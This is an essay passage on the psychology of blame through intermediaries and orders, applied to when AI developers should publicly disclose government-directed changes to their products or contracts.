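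Lucas Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011) makes this habit harder to defend. In his experiments, a player could keep money from a poorer player directly or sell that opportunity to an intermediary. A third party could punish only the original player. Third parties still punished that player less for going through an intermediary, even though the poorer player ended up with less money. This held even when the intermediary was completely passive.

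Powerless intermediaries can attract blame too. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman let the delegate choose only between two unfair allocations. The person who delegated, and so made a fair result impossible, was still punished less for doing so, and the delegate was punished more. This suggests that a company that obeys an order it cannot refuse could be blamed even if it explains its lack of options, since everybody in the experiment knew the options in advance and some still punished the delegate.

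Orders may also change how people experience their own actions. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Emilie Caspar and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a few dozen pairs of women. One woman in each pair could press a key to take a little money from the other or give her a painful electric shock. Sometimes she chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter standing beside her told her what to do. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second, and she estimated the delay. People usually perceive this delay as shorter when they act voluntarily. When following orders, the women gave longer estimates, closer to those for movements they had not made themselves, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone.

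*Only Giving Orders?* (2018), a follow-up by Caspar and two colleagues, found that people who gave orders also had a weaker sense of agency than people who acted for themselves. If something similar happens between a ministry and a developer, both may sincerely feel that the other decided. But these experiments measured a feeling, and the woman who pressed the key on command still gave the shock and could have refused.

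Surveys seldom ask people to divide blame for military AI between the company that made it and the commander who used it. The closest evidence comes from Markus Kneer and Markus Christen. Their *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) reports how people in the United States, Germany and Japan judged a strike amounting to a war crime, committed either by people or by an autonomous weapon. Many were willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. A company and a ministry might therefore both benefit if people say "the AI chose the target", although the study did not test public statements by either.

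All of this is weak evidence about real firms and states. The players in the economic games were strangers dividing small sums, and they knew exactly who had chosen what. In the disputes over Fable and GPT-5.6, outsiders could not establish that. A player in Zurich also could not threaten the others with export controls, hire lobbyists or withhold a report until after an election. The experiments also measure whom people blame, which may differ from whom they ought to blame. Coffman's third parties were more lenient toward someone who had left the poorest player worse off, and a court or legislature should try to avoid the same mistake.

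People may be able to correct their leniency toward indirect harm by comparing it with direct harm. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), Neeru Paharia and colleagues asked people to judge a drug company that either raised a medicine's price itself or sold the rights to a smaller firm that then raised the price. People judged the indirect route less harshly, but this leniency weakened or disappeared when they compared the two routes side by side. A committee questioning a developer could use the same method by considering how it would judge the company for doing directly what it had enabled its customer to do.

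### When disowning is owed, optional or misleading

A developer owes the public a statement when officials have changed something that affects outsiders, those outsiders would otherwise blame the developer's judgement, and the law permits disclosure. The customers who lost Fable were owed a statement, and so is a hospital network that a developer leaves off an early-access list because an official objected. The statement should say which office was involved, whether it ordered or requested the change, and when, but it need not include the developer's opinion.

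Officials could reasonably complain that such a duty would discourage useful conversations. During the pandemic, platforms often asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to check facts for them, and nobody would benefit from a public announcement of every email. The duty should cover only cases in which an official sought a particular result and the company changed its conduct. For minor requests, a regular report listing them by agency would be enough. Officials have a stronger duty than the company to disclose their own decisions, but the company must disclose them because officials may not.

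A statement is optional when everyone already knows that the government made the decision. Anthropic did not need to announce that it had not picked targets in Iran, because hardly anyone thought it had. Stating disagreement publicly is usually optional too. Companies have no general duty to share their views on policy, and a supplier that comments on every military operation may encourage its customers to hide things from it.

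Silence is harder to defend when the company knows something that the public doesn't. If a developer discovers that its model misread the files behind a fatal strike, it should tell investigators or a legislative committee with the right clearances, even if it never issues a public statement or gives an opinion of the war. The ministry may call this disloyal, and may be right that the contract forbids it, but the developer should have refused to sign a contract that prevents it from reporting a deadly fault to the people who oversee the ministry.

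A developer misleads the public when it gives the government's instruction as the reason for something it would have done anyway. It also misleads the public when it blames the customer for a limitation it accepted in the contract, as Google would if it said only that it "cannot" suspend an Israeli agency. A developer that learns of an abuse and keeps supplying the abuser is also being misleading if it still cites the original instruction.

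A company can publish the plan it had before officials called. Companies could object that their motives are usually mixed and that they can't know for certain what they would have done without the pressure, but publishing the earlier plan doesn't require that certainty. A rule that only a company acting purely under compulsion may mention the government would have kept Zuckerberg quiet for good. If OpenAI had written that it meant to begin with, say, 200 customers and that officials had reduced the list to 20, outsiders could have questioned OpenAI about the first number and the White House about the second.
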